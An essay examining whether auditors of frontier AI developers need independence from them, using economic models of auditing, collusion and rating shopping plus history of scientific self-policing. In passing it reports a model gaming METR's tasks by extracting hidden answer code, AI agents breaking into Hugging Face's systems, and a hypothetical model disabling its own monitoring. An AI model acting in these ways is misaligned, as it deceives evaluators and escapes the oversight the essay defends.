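# Independence of auditors from developers in evaluating frontier AI safety practices

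## What an independent audit of an AI developer is

In an independent audit of an AI developer, outsiders examine the company's safety work, and people who cannot examine it themselves rely on the outsiders' conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes roughly this kind of arrangement. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will send staff into OpenAI for six weeks to judge how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and may ask for deletions from the report.

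Outsiders have checked company accounts, factory emissions and aircraft designs for much longer than they have checked AI, and most knowledge of how reliable such checks are comes from those fields. The question for AI is whether the people who set or check a developer's safety practices should be different people, with separate interests, from those who build the systems.

Here, a developer is a company that trains and deploys frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best available. Safety practices are whatever the developer does to limit risk: testing, safeguards, security, monitoring, and rules for deciding whether to train or release a model. An evaluator is anyone, inside or outside the company, who tests a model or examines those practices.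 An auditor is an outside evaluator who checks the developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion that others rely on.

That last definition does not ensure that an auditor is independent. A firm can be separate from the developer, apply a standard and sign a report, yet still have strong incentives to please the company. The definition is still fairly demanding, because it requires a fixed standard. Transluce will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests but has named no fixed standard that the tests must meet, so its pilot is an outside assessment that falls short of an audit.

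### Who checks, and what they check

A developer knows its own system best, which is the argument for self-assessment, but it is also racing to release that system. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. They add that even without greed, close-knit teams tend to censor their own doubts and explain warnings away together.

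A company can move the review to a separate body within the same organisation. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit foundation that oversees the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes Zico Kolter of that committee as saying that it twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that nobody pushed back. This is a considerable power, and Transluce lists nothing like it among its own terms. But the campaign group also notes that outsiders know little about when or why the committee used it, so the public again has to rely on what insiders say.

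In a third-party audit, the auditor belongs to a different organisation from the developer, but it may not be independent in other ways. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the exercise from Anthropic's side. Each company was a third party with a commercial motive to find fault in the other's models, but their testers worked in the same field, with the same training and similar ideas of what a safe model looks like. An auditor can have different interests from the developer but the same professional background, or the reverse.

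The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists three functions for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own results, testing the model with different methods, and supplementing the developer's staff where it lacks expertise or people. A specialist hired for the third function is a contractor and isn't checking the developer's work. This distinction matters when a company announces several outside engagements at once and describes all of them as independent.

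Testing a model is also different from examining an organisation. An evaluator tests a model by giving it questions or tasks and scoring its responses. Examining an organisation involves reading internal records, interviewing staff and finding out whether the company did what it promised. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations conducted on models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, arguing that a model can cause harm even if it is never released and that risk depends on security and governance as well as on the software. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) does some of both. Its June 2026 progress report (METR 2026) lists a test of an OpenAI model alongside reviews of companies' written risk assessments. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds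 Good Evaluators*, complains that none of the four outside engagements OpenAI announced in November 2026 covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. An evaluator who does examine this depends far more on the company's cooperation and is liable to criticise named people instead of a product.

An audit's value also depends on who writes the standard. Even an entirely honest auditor will produce a clean report if the standard is lenient, so separating the auditor from the developer achieves little if the developer wrote the rules. AI developers have written many of these rules. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends how outsiders should design their tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September the company named four areas and seven principles for its assessors, including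 time to fix findings before publication. Some of this is sensible, since the company knows where a test is likely to go wrong. Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, but it sets minimum conditions for doing an evaluation (time, access, disclosure of conflicts) and does not specify how safe a developer has to be. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that there are no technical standards yet for measuring dangerous capabilities.

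### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditing distinguishes independence in fact from independence in appearance, and AI evaluators now need the same distinction. An auditor is independent in fact when no interest, pressure or loyalty biases their judgement, and independent in appearance when a reasonable, informed outsider would see no cause to doubt that judgement. Nobody else can inspect an auditor's mind, so rules mostly address appearance, by forbidding conflicts of interest or requiring their disclosure. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal tie that gives an auditor a reason to favour one conclusion, and having one does not prove misconduct.

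METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how an evaluation can be independent in fact but not in appearance. METR (2026) worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR says that it understood the review to be about trade secrets and changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of it. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If METR's account is right, and nothing suggests otherwise, the evaluation was independent in fact. It did not appear independent because a weaker evaluator could have softened its findings and still published the same reassurance under the same contract.

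The same evaluation shows why it is hard for readers to judge results without considering who produced them. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted those attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours, and when it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error. METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. An evaluator with a motive to favour one result could have published only the figure that suited it, without lying.

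### Five ties between auditor and developer

The first tie between an auditor and a developer is financial. Under the usual arrangement in other industries, known as "client pays," the party under examination chooses and pays its auditor, which may also sell it other services. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems and staff. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools. Developers can also provide support in kind. METR accepts no compensation for assessing risk, but developers give it access to models and let it use them for free.

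Selection concerns who picks the auditor. A developer that picks its own can choose a lenient one, and even an auditor it has never pressured knows that it could choose someone else next time. OpenAI picked its own assessors in 2026 and in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), also approves each member of their teams. According to Transluce, the permitted grounds for screening are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but OpenAI applies them itself.

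Access covers what the auditor sees, for how long, and whether the developer invites the auditor back. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with its Astra model before release, but that it got four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Having less time limits what an auditor can find, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

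An audit's publication terms determine who controls the report. Developers commonly keep a redaction right, a contractual power to remove material from the public version. Some terms are more restrictive. For example, Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about it.

The last kind of tie is personal, and includes past and future jobs, shareholdings, friendships and shared identity. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects have close personal relationships with company employees.

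An auditor that removes one tie to a developer may still have others. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether to give it more access than the contract promised. An unpaid evaluator whose programme depends on the next invitation may be under as much pressure as a paid one. METR says, in a disclosure quoted by NPR, that working with unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than a hundred signatories, covers several ties. It says that developers should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, that no payment should depend on the findings, and that developers should have limited time to redact a report and only a few listed grounds for doing so. It does not ask developers to give up the choice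 of evaluator, and it asks for personal ties to be disclosed and mitigated.

### Who does the work, and why 2026

At the end of 2026, three kinds of organisation do most of this work: nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes. The nonprofits include METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The commercial firms include Accenture, the cybersecurity assessor Schellman, and Vals AI, which measures how models perform at specialised tasks and raised $40 million from investors in August, according to newmoney's *Η ασφάλεια της AI απέναντι στα συμφέροντα μιας αγοράς τρισ*. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), wrote about a loophole in government plans for AI audits in *Schellman CEO*, which carries a note that her company sells such services. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation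 and the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues credit both institutes with finding faults that developers fixed before release. Academics also do some evaluation. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Demand for auditors' judgement rose sharply that year. In July OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside each developer to verify that it had. Six technology companies then promised outside assessment in a voluntary accord at the White House. By mid-November California had sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*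 reports that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That week OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors.

### The claim and its strongest rival

The claim under test is that audits work better when auditors' interests and identities are separate from developers'. The strongest opposing view is that competent auditing needs people close to the developers, and that separation keeps auditors impartial but leaves them knowing too little. Internal teams know their systems deeply, as the Frontier Model Forum says. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone expert enough to evaluate these systems will probably have crossed paths with the people who make them. In Krywko's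 *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to people, so a million documents are as useless to them as none, and that an audit team has to match the development team role for role.

Chiodo also gives an argument against closeness. He says that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to the Friday drinks become part of the company and find it hard to criticise their friends. Both of his observations can be true. An audit succeeds only if the auditor finds the fault and then reports it, and being close to the builders plausibly makes faults easier to find but harder to report. The two sides disagree about how large each effect is, and about whether auditors can have access to people and knowledge without the money, career and friendship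 ties that usually come with it. Paying auditors from a neutral fund would not reduce their expertise, but barring everyone who has ever worked at a developer might exclude a great deal of it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on auditor independence, and they support different conclusions. An economic model can show what a paid auditor would do under stated assumptions about fees and the risk of exposure, but not whether real auditors fit those assumptions. Laboratory experiments assign people to groups at random, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the assignment, but the participants usually play for small stakes and have no career to lose. Field experiments use random assignment in a working trade. They are rare, and the large one on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives direct evidence only about that trade. Official records cover thousands of real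 verdicts, but companies with lenient checkers may have differed from the rest beforehand. Case histories can show who knew what and who kept quiet. However, investigators mostly write them after disasters, so there are few records of cases where a checker close to the builders caught the fault in time.

Applying any of this to AI adds further uncertainty. In a procedure known as a back-check, a second team returns to a factory chimney unannounced and measures it again, which can catch an auditor who reported falsely. But a second evaluator of an AI model needs the developer's permission to see anything secret, and may then face the same choice between 11 hours and 270. Because there are only a few frontier developers, an evaluator that loses the goodwill of one loses access to a large part of the field it studies.

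## Economic models of a paid auditor

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, combined the two steps of a successful audit, finding a fault and reporting it, in a definition that Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count among the two most cited in the field. She defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This equals the chance of finding the fault times the chance of reporting it once found. (Strictly, she meant the market's estimate of this probability, since outsiders can't observe the true one.)

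This definition helps with the dispute about how close auditors should be to developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a distant auditor finds half of a developer's serious faults and reports them all, for a quality of 0.5. An auditor close to the developer might find 80% of the faults, but does better only by reporting more than 62.5% of them. So closeness can improve an audit even if the auditor reports a smaller share of the faults found, as long as detection improves enough to make up for it.

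### How future income rewards silence

DeAngelo also explained why an auditor might not report, and *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out her reasoning. An auditor's first year with a client costs more than later years because the auditor has to learn the business. Firms competing for a new client therefore bid below cost in the first year and expect to recover the loss through later fees. Economists call the later surplus a client-specific quasi-rent, meaning income above the costs the auditor could avoid by dropping the client. The auditor loses this surplus if the client leaves early, which gives the client bargaining power over the auditor.

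Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown empirically that auditing has a significant learning curve. This is a fair criticism of the explanation for low first-year bids, but any profit that the auditor expects from keeping the client creates the same temptation, with or without a learning curve.

In this example with invented numbers, an auditor finds a serious fault at a client whose future business is worth $10 million to the auditor. An adverse report would have a 60% chance of losing the client, so staying silent saves an expected $6 million. A suppressed fault would have a 10% chance of coming to light and costing the auditor $30 million in lawsuits and lost business, so silence has an expected cost of $3 million. An auditor that cares only about money is therefore $3 million better off, on average, if it stays silent.

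If a third party, such as a regulator, appoints the auditor and the client has almost no say in whether the auditor stays, the probability of losing the client after an adverse report falls to 0.05. Staying silent then saves the auditor only $0.5 million and still risks $3 million, so an auditor with the same skill and morals does better by reporting.

In general, an auditor gains financially by staying silent when *qV* > *pL*, where *V* is the value of the future relationship, *q* is the probability that an adverse report ends it, *p* is the probability of exposure and *L* is the cost of exposure. Changing who appoints the auditor lowers *q*, a fixed term with no renewal lowers *V*, back-checks raise *p*, and legal liability raises *L*. In the original example, reporting would become the better choice if *q* fell below 0.3, *p* rose above 0.2 or *L* rose above $60 million. Separating the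 auditor from the client is therefore one of several remedies, and a weak separation might not be enough.

Many auditors would report the fault anyway, out of conscience or professional pride. The calculation measures the financial pressure on them but can't predict how many will give in to it. It also assumes that those who give in do so knowingly, but self-interest can bias a person's judgement without their noticing.

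### Access in place of fees

The same reasoning applies to an evaluator that takes no money from the developer. Let *V* be the value of future access to the developer's models and staff. Access lets a nonprofit publish research that nobody else can do, which helps it recruit staff and win grants. Suppose the nonprofit would give up $10 million of funding to keep this access, and that a harsh report would end the access with probability 0.6. Staying silent again saves the equivalent of $6 million on average. If exposure is as likely and as costly as before, the unpaid evaluator has the same incentive to stay silent as the paid auditor.

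Paying this evaluator from a neutral fund would change little, because the developer would still control the things the evaluator values. A right to return that the developer could not withdraw would help much more, because it would reduce *q*. METR acknowledges that it has an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers, which fits this account but doesn't show that METR has ever softened a finding.

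A nonprofit may lose more than a commercial firm if its silence is exposed, since donors and the public support it largely because they trust it. If exposure would cost it the equivalent of $100 million, silence would carry an expected loss of $10 million, and reporting would be the better choice. On the other hand, staff who care a great deal about safety may value access more, because they believe their presence makes the developer safer, and they could talk themselves into softening one report so that they can evaluate the next model.

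### Do large auditors have more to lose?

DeAngelo argued that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones. A firm caught concealing one client's fault may lose other clients too, because people no longer trust its signature. She called the income from those other clients a collateral bond. In the example, suppose that an exposed auditor loses a tenth of its other clients, each worth $10 million, and nothing else. The chance of exposure is 0.1. An auditor with five other clients would lose $5 million if exposed, so its expected loss is $0.5 million. One with 200 would lose $200 million, so its expected loss is $20 million, which exceeds the $6 million that silence saves.

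Simunic and Stein find parts of this argument vague, particularly the link between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a fault. They also review early tests of whether large firms supply better audits and call the results suggestive but inconclusive. In one, Nichols and Smith examined 51 listed American companies that switched between large and smaller audit firms from 1973 to 1979. Share prices moved in the predicted directions, but the differences were not statistically significant.

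A more basic objection is that a partner or local office, rather than the firm as a whole, decides what goes into a report. A client that is trivial to the firm may provide most of that partner's work. The partner could lose a promotion if the client leaves, while hundreds of colleagues share the damage from a scandal. A large firm's size alone doesn't solve this problem, but the firm can reduce it by having a partner from another office review the report, or by not tying pay to client retention.

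The argument is weaker still for frontier AI, where there are only a few developers and each is a large client. DeAngelo's bond also depends on the other clients punishing leniency. They might do so if regulators or customers stopped believing the auditor. But they can see how harshly the auditor treats one developer and may prefer to hire a more lenient one, which would give the auditor a further reason not to report problems.

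### When the seller also diagnoses the need

Some experts, typically those who do repairs, tell customers what they need and then sell it to them. Even after the work is done, the customer often can't tell whether it was necessary. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni named what such experts sell credence goods. They argued that a seller keeps adding unnecessary work until the extra profit no longer makes up for the growing risk that the customer will go elsewhere.

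*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) puts this and later work into a common model. A car has either a minor or a major fault, and only the mechanic can find out which. A cheap repair fixes the minor fault, and an expensive one fixes either. A dishonest mechanic can undertreat (do the cheap repair on a major fault), overtreat (do the expensive repair on a minor one) or overcharge (do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one). The car runs afterwards in every case except undertreatment, so the customer notices only that kind of cheating.

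The mechanic may be honest even when the same person diagnoses and repairs. Suppose customers are alike, must accept the repair after the diagnosis, and can verify which repair they received. The mechanic can't overcharge, but could still recommend whichever repair is more profitable. Customers can work this out from the posted prices, so they prefer a mechanic who makes the same profit on both repairs and has no reason to lie. If customers can't verify the repair but the mechanic is liable for failures, a single price for both repairs also keeps the mechanic honest. In auditing, well-designed payment or liability can therefore sometimes substitute for a separate organisation.

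Separation becomes useful when customers can seek a second opinion and can't verify the work, but the mechanic is still liable if the car doesn't run. Some garages then specialise in minor repairs. They diagnose honestly because they gain nothing by inventing a major fault, which the customer would take elsewhere for repair. This requires several competing garages, and a diagnosis must cost less than the difference in cost between a major and a minor repair multiplied by the probability that the fault is minor. The condition is *d* < (1 − *h*)(*C* − *c*), where *d* is the cost of a diagnosis, *h* is the probability of a major fault, and *C* and *c* are the costs of major and minor repairs.

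This arrangement duplicates work because every customer with a major fault pays for two diagnoses, which adds *hd* to the average bill. Dulleck and Kerschbamer contrast prescribing drugs, which is easy to separate from selling them, with surgery, where diagnosis and treatment overlap so much that separating them would waste a lot of effort.

A consulting firm that assesses a developer's safeguards and also sells improvements has the mechanic's incentive to find faults that it can fix for a fee. A developer that assesses itself has an incentive to overlook faults, since it pays for the repairs. A separate auditor avoids both problems but has to relearn much of what the builders already know. That relearning is the best argument for closeness, and under the condition above, the argument's strength depends on how much the relearning costs compared with what separation saves. The mechanic's customer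 bears the whole cost of a bad repair, but much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people who are neither its developer nor its users. An audit could therefore be worth far more to the public than to the company paying for it.

The model also applies to the audit as a product. If customers can neither verify the work nor hold the expert liable, the expert always does the cheap job, whatever the fault. Customers who foresee this either pay only what the cheap job is worth to them or don't hire the expert. Readers of an audit report are often in this position, because they can't tell a thorough examination from a quick one. Publishing the tests and the time spent would help them verify the work. Liability is harder to arrange. Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge this difficulty for repairs, since a bad repair may hold for a while and a later breakdown may have another cause.

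### Collusion between the auditor and the audited

In the models so far, the auditor keeps quiet for fear of losing something, but it might also do so because it receives something in return. Jean Tirole's 1986 model of hierarchies has a principal who wants information, an agent who has it, and a supervisor whom the principal hires to find it. In an AI audit, the principal would be the public or a regulator, the agent would be the developer, and the supervisor would be the auditor.

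In the model, the agent knows how productive it is and gains by hiding this from the principal, who would otherwise demand more output for the same pay. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the agent's productivity, which it can conceal but not forge. When the proof would hurt the agent, the supervisor can agree to report that it found nothing in exchange for a share of what the agent saves. The principal can prevent this deal by paying the supervisor more to produce the proof than the agent would pay to conceal it, or by reducing what the agent gains from concealment. Both measures are costly, so a supervisor open to bribery is worth less to the principal than an honest one, even if the agent never pays a bribe.

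Having someone else appoint the auditor has a limited effect, because the developer can still pay the auditor to stay silent. In the earlier example, an auditor appointed this way is $2.5 million better off reporting than staying silent. If a delayed launch would cost the developer $50 million (also an invented figure), the developer can easily afford to offer more than $2.5 million for silence. Cash bribes are illegal and risky, so the payment would more likely be a consulting contract or a well-paid job a year later. Restrictions on auditors' outside business and later employment are worth having even when a neutral body chooses the auditor, because they make such payments harder.

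Rewarding auditors for adverse findings is less attractive in AI than in Tirole's model, because the evidence is harder to verify. In the model, the supervisor can't forge proof, so it can't earn the reward by exaggerating. An AI evaluator often has to decide how to count ambiguous behaviour, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and a reward for adverse findings would give it a motive to choose the most alarming figure. Tirole argued that if nothing in the supervisor's reports can be verified, the principal can't make any use of them.

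Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, also consider an earlier deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. They find that the principal can ignore this possibility under some conditions on how readily and cheaply supervision produces information. AI audits are often slow and expensive, so this result offers little reassurance. The earlier deal is also safer for the auditor, because it can blame a lack of time for a test it never ran, whereas burying a finding may leave notes or emails that expose it. In DeAngelo's terms, a conflict of interest can therefore reduce the chance of finding a fault as well as the chance of reporting it.

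### Shopping for a favourable rating

A company that can consult several auditors and publish only the opinion it likes may not need to corrupt any of them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models this for agencies that rate the risk of bonds and similar investments. In the model, an agency posts its fee, examines an investment and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is good or bad, then shows the seller a proposed rating. The seller pays only if it wants the rating published, so the agency has a reason to propose a favorable one.

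The agency loses reputation if an investment it rated highly defaults. In the model, half of all investments are good and never default, while the rest may default. After a bad signal, the agency's expected loss from inflating the rating is therefore the accuracy of its signal, times the default probability of a bad investment, times the damage to its reputation. It inflates the rating when the fee exceeds this expected loss. Some investors take ratings at face value, which raises what a seller will pay for a good one. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and the agency is less likely to be caught. They also find that an agency is more inclined to inflate ratings for sellers who bring repeat business or large issues, which supports the objection that an important client can matter more to a firm than its general reputation.

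Bolton and colleagues find that, under a broad range of assumptions, a market with two rating agencies is less efficient than a market with one. Two ratings carry more information than one, but the seller also has two chances to get a good rating and can suppress a bad one. When they extend the model to two periods, so that reputation depends on future profits, the single agency always does better. These results suggest that encouraging more firms to enter the market may not be enough to improve AI auditing.

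Shopping can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that three evaluators each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and that their errors are independent. A developer with such a model that secretly commissions all three and publishes the most favourable report has a 49% chance of getting a false clearance (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488), even though each evaluator could truthfully say that nobody had influenced its conclusion. Bolton and colleagues cite earlier models with truthful agencies in which noisier information gives sellers more opportunity to shop, and AI evaluations are noisy.

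Bolton and colleagues also examine remedies. If the seller has to pay before seeing the rating, the agency no longer gains by inflating it. But the seller can still hide bad ratings, so they recommend compulsory disclosure of every rating a seller requests. They add that an agency paid in advance may put less effort into getting the rating right, so its methods may need oversight.

### When reputation fails to discipline auditors

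In these models, auditors report faults largely because they fear exposure. An auditor is exposed only if a fault causes harm, outsiders learn of the harm, and investigators trace it to something the auditor saw or should have seen. The 0.1 chance of exposure in the main example might be the product of a 0.5 chance that the fault causes harm, a 0.5 chance that the harm becomes public, and a 0.4 chance that someone traces it to the auditor.

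Suppose now that the fault has only a 0.05 chance of causing harm. The chance of exposure falls to 0.01 and the expected cost of silence to $0.3 million. That is less than the $0.5 million that silence saves even when someone else appoints the auditor, so independent appointment, which worked well in the original example, fails here. This result holds even if the fault is far more dangerous than the first one, because a firm worth $30 million can lose at most $30 million, whether the harm to others is $100 million or $100 billion.

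Delay also lowers the expected cost of silence. If exposure would come only after ten years, and the auditor discounts future losses at 10% a year, the $30 million penalty is worth about $11.6 million today and the expected cost falls from $3 million to about $1.2 million. The partner who signed the report may also have retired before the exposure.

When an AI failure is conspicuous, as the break-in at Hugging Face was, the public can blame the developer without knowing whether any auditor had examined the relevant safeguards or what the auditor wrote before redaction. This secrecy protects careless auditors as well as developers, and it prevents careful auditors from earning credit for their work.

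Even when outsiders watch the auditor closely, concern for reputation can encourage the wrong behaviour. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention work by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki on "bad reputation", in which an honest mechanic avoids recommending a new engine, even to customers who need one, for fear of looking like a cheat who recommends it to everybody. An honest AI evaluator might similarly hold back a true warning for fear of seeming alarmist.

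## Why people who produce knowledge and people who judge it want different things

In the economic models, an auditor has a financial incentive to hide a fault it already knows about. Developers can make mistakes before they know of any fault, without being dishonest. They benefit when others accept their result, especially if it is new and they announce it first. People who rely on the result benefit only if it is right, and for them, learning that a safeguard fails can be as useful as learning that it works.

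Suppose a team has built a safeguard for a new model, and everyone inside and outside the company agrees it has an 80% chance of working (all the numbers are invented). Releasing the model brings the team 10 units of credit. If the safeguard doesn't work, there is a 50% chance that someone exposes the failure and the team loses 30 units. Releasing now is therefore worth 7 units to the team on average (10 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 30). If the team first runs a perfect test, and releases only if the safeguard passes, it can expect 8 units (0.8 × 10). The test is worth 1 unit to the team, so if it takes a month and a month's delay loses the team more than 1 unit, the team does better to skip it.

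The public gains 10 from a release with a working safeguard and loses 90 from a release with a broken one. Without the test, it can expect to lose 10 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90). With the test, it can expect to gain 8, so the test is worth 18 to the public. The team and the public disagree about how much more checking is worthwhile, even though neither lies or misjudges the odds, and the team makes the decision.

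### How scientists police one another

Scientists have long faced this problem, since each produces results and relies on other people's. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) identified four norms that scientists feel bound by. One, organised scepticism, requires them to suspend judgement about a claim and examine it with detachment against evidence and logic. Another is disinterestedness. Merton thought scientists mostly behave well because other experts can check their results, a process he compared to policing. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than anyone else.

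Merton also explained why scientists care about being first. Once they publish a discovery they no longer own it, so all they can keep is recognition, which they get for originality. He saw that this competition might tempt scientists to cheat to outdo their rivals, but thought that policing left them little opportunity. His remark that fraud is virtually absent from science now looks too generous, because scientists have since documented a good deal of it, along with milder practices such as dropping inconvenient data.

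The more useful part of Merton's argument is about when scientists' policing of one another works. Results have to be public, and the people who judge them have to be experts. He expected trouble when qualified peers lose their control and when experts address lay people, who often can't tell a genuine claim from a spurious one. A developer's safety claims can fail both conditions, because much of the evidence is secret and the claims are largely for customers, regulators and the public. A researcher who moves from a university to a developer may keep the same personal standards and still produce less reliable claims, because fewer competent people can check them.

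### What competition for credit achieves

Ambition also does science some good. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They have two methods, and everyone agrees which is more promising. If every chemist cares only about using the better method, they all choose it, and nobody is working on the other if the better one fails.

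Kitcher then imagines chemists who only want to win a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a chemist's chance of winning is *p*(*n*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of people using the method and *p*(*n*) is the probability that it succeeds. A method becomes less attractive as it gets crowded, so some chemists switch to another.

For example, suppose 90 chemists can choose between two methods, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with a 30% chance. At most one can succeed, and a few people are enough to give either method its full chance. If everyone uses the better method, the community has a 60% chance of finding the structure. Selfish chemists settle with 60 on the better method and 30 on the other, where each has a 1% chance of the prize and nobody gains by switching. This gives the community a 90% chance of success.

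Kitcher's model therefore gives a good reason to reward people for producing knowledge, but it assumes that everyone can recognise whether an answer is correct. In a second model, about competing theories, he assumes that a theory which overcomes all its known problems is true. He says this removes any worry about false positives, though he acknowledges in a footnote that ingenious people might keep a false theory looking plausible. He shows how self-interest can distribute the work of discovery once someone else has solved the problem of judging the answers.

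The philosopher Michael Strevens defended the priority rule, which gives the first discoverer all or nearly all the credit. According to *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero 2017), Strevens argued that the rule draws more people to the most promising projects and that a second discovery of the same thing adds nothing for society. Romero objects that the first discovery may not be real. If it isn't, the second team's work was valuable, and the winner has taken the credit without contributing anything.

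### What peer review can and can't check

Scientists usually establish priority by publishing in a peer-reviewed journal. Romero points out that the reviewers read the methods and judge whether the experiment would give the same result if repeated, but don't repeat it themselves.

His main example is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported that people remembered words better in a test if they practised those words afterwards. The paper contained nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and a leading journal published it after review by two editors and four reviewers. Bem had followed the accepted methods of his field, more carefully than many of his colleagues. Three other researchers then repeated one of the experiments in three laboratories and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem's paper rejected theirs because it didn't publish direct replications,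 and a second journal also rejected it.

Few people would have relied on Bem's result, but companies rely on cancer research when they choose which drugs to develop. Scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen tried to reproduce 53 landmark cancer papers, sometimes with the original researchers supervising, and succeeded with only 11%. Other scientists had cited the papers that failed about as often as those that held up. Amgen was about to spend its own money on these findings, so it had a strong reason to find out which were wrong. The original researchers had already received their credit, and the reward system didn't require them to check their findings again.

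A failed replication doesn't prove that the original result was false, since the second team may have made the mistake. But both cases suggest that reading a report is a weak substitute for repeating the work. Romero adds that a team's own successful repeats shouldn't convince anyone, because a badly calibrated instrument or a hopeful experimenter will produce the same error twice. In psychology, most of the few published replications come from the original team. A developer that runs its own safety test ten times has the same problem, and an outsider who only reads the results is in the same position as Bem's reviewers.

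### The argument from identity

The producers discussed so far wanted something for themselves, either credit or an early release. Some advocates of independence make the stronger claim that people who think of themselves as builders, or who share the builders' mission, see risks as the builders do even when they have no money or credit at stake.

Merton describes something similar among scientists in the First World War. In 1914, 93 German scientists and scholars signed a manifesto, and German, French and English researchers began to accuse one another of bias, dishonesty and incompetence. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that German science had too much of the geometric spirit and too little finesse. They had spent their careers judging work from other countries on its merits, but loyalty seems to have changed their judgement without anyone paying them. Merton adds that scientists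 of all nationalities still professed the standard of judging work regardless of its country of origin, and that even the accusations of bias depended on it.

In AI, people's professional identity might affect which comparison they think of first. Suppose a model tried to switch off its own monitoring in three of a thousand test runs. An engineer who has spent a year on the model may notice that its predecessor did this in ten runs, and see a bug that is nearly fixed. Someone who has spent a career investigating accidents may work out that a million runs a day would produce 3,000 attempts. Both have read the record correctly, but they will probably write different reports. Sharing a developer's mission can have a similar effect. An evaluator who believes the world is safer with a careful developer in the lead will see any delay to that developer's model as harmful to safety, and so will demand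 stronger evidence before recommending one.

This claim is harder to test than the one about money, and people can abuse it by attributing any expert conclusion they dislike to the expert's loyalties. Builders who rate a risk as low may do so out of loyalty or because they know more about it. We can't tell which from their opinions alone, although laboratory experiments can help.

Strong attachment to an idea can even be useful among people who produce knowledge. Kitcher gives the example of the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept defending continental drift after geophysicists had apparently shown it was impossible. His stubbornness helped keep a good idea alive, and it did little harm because geologists could wait decades for better evidence. A stubborn auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release next month can do much more damage.

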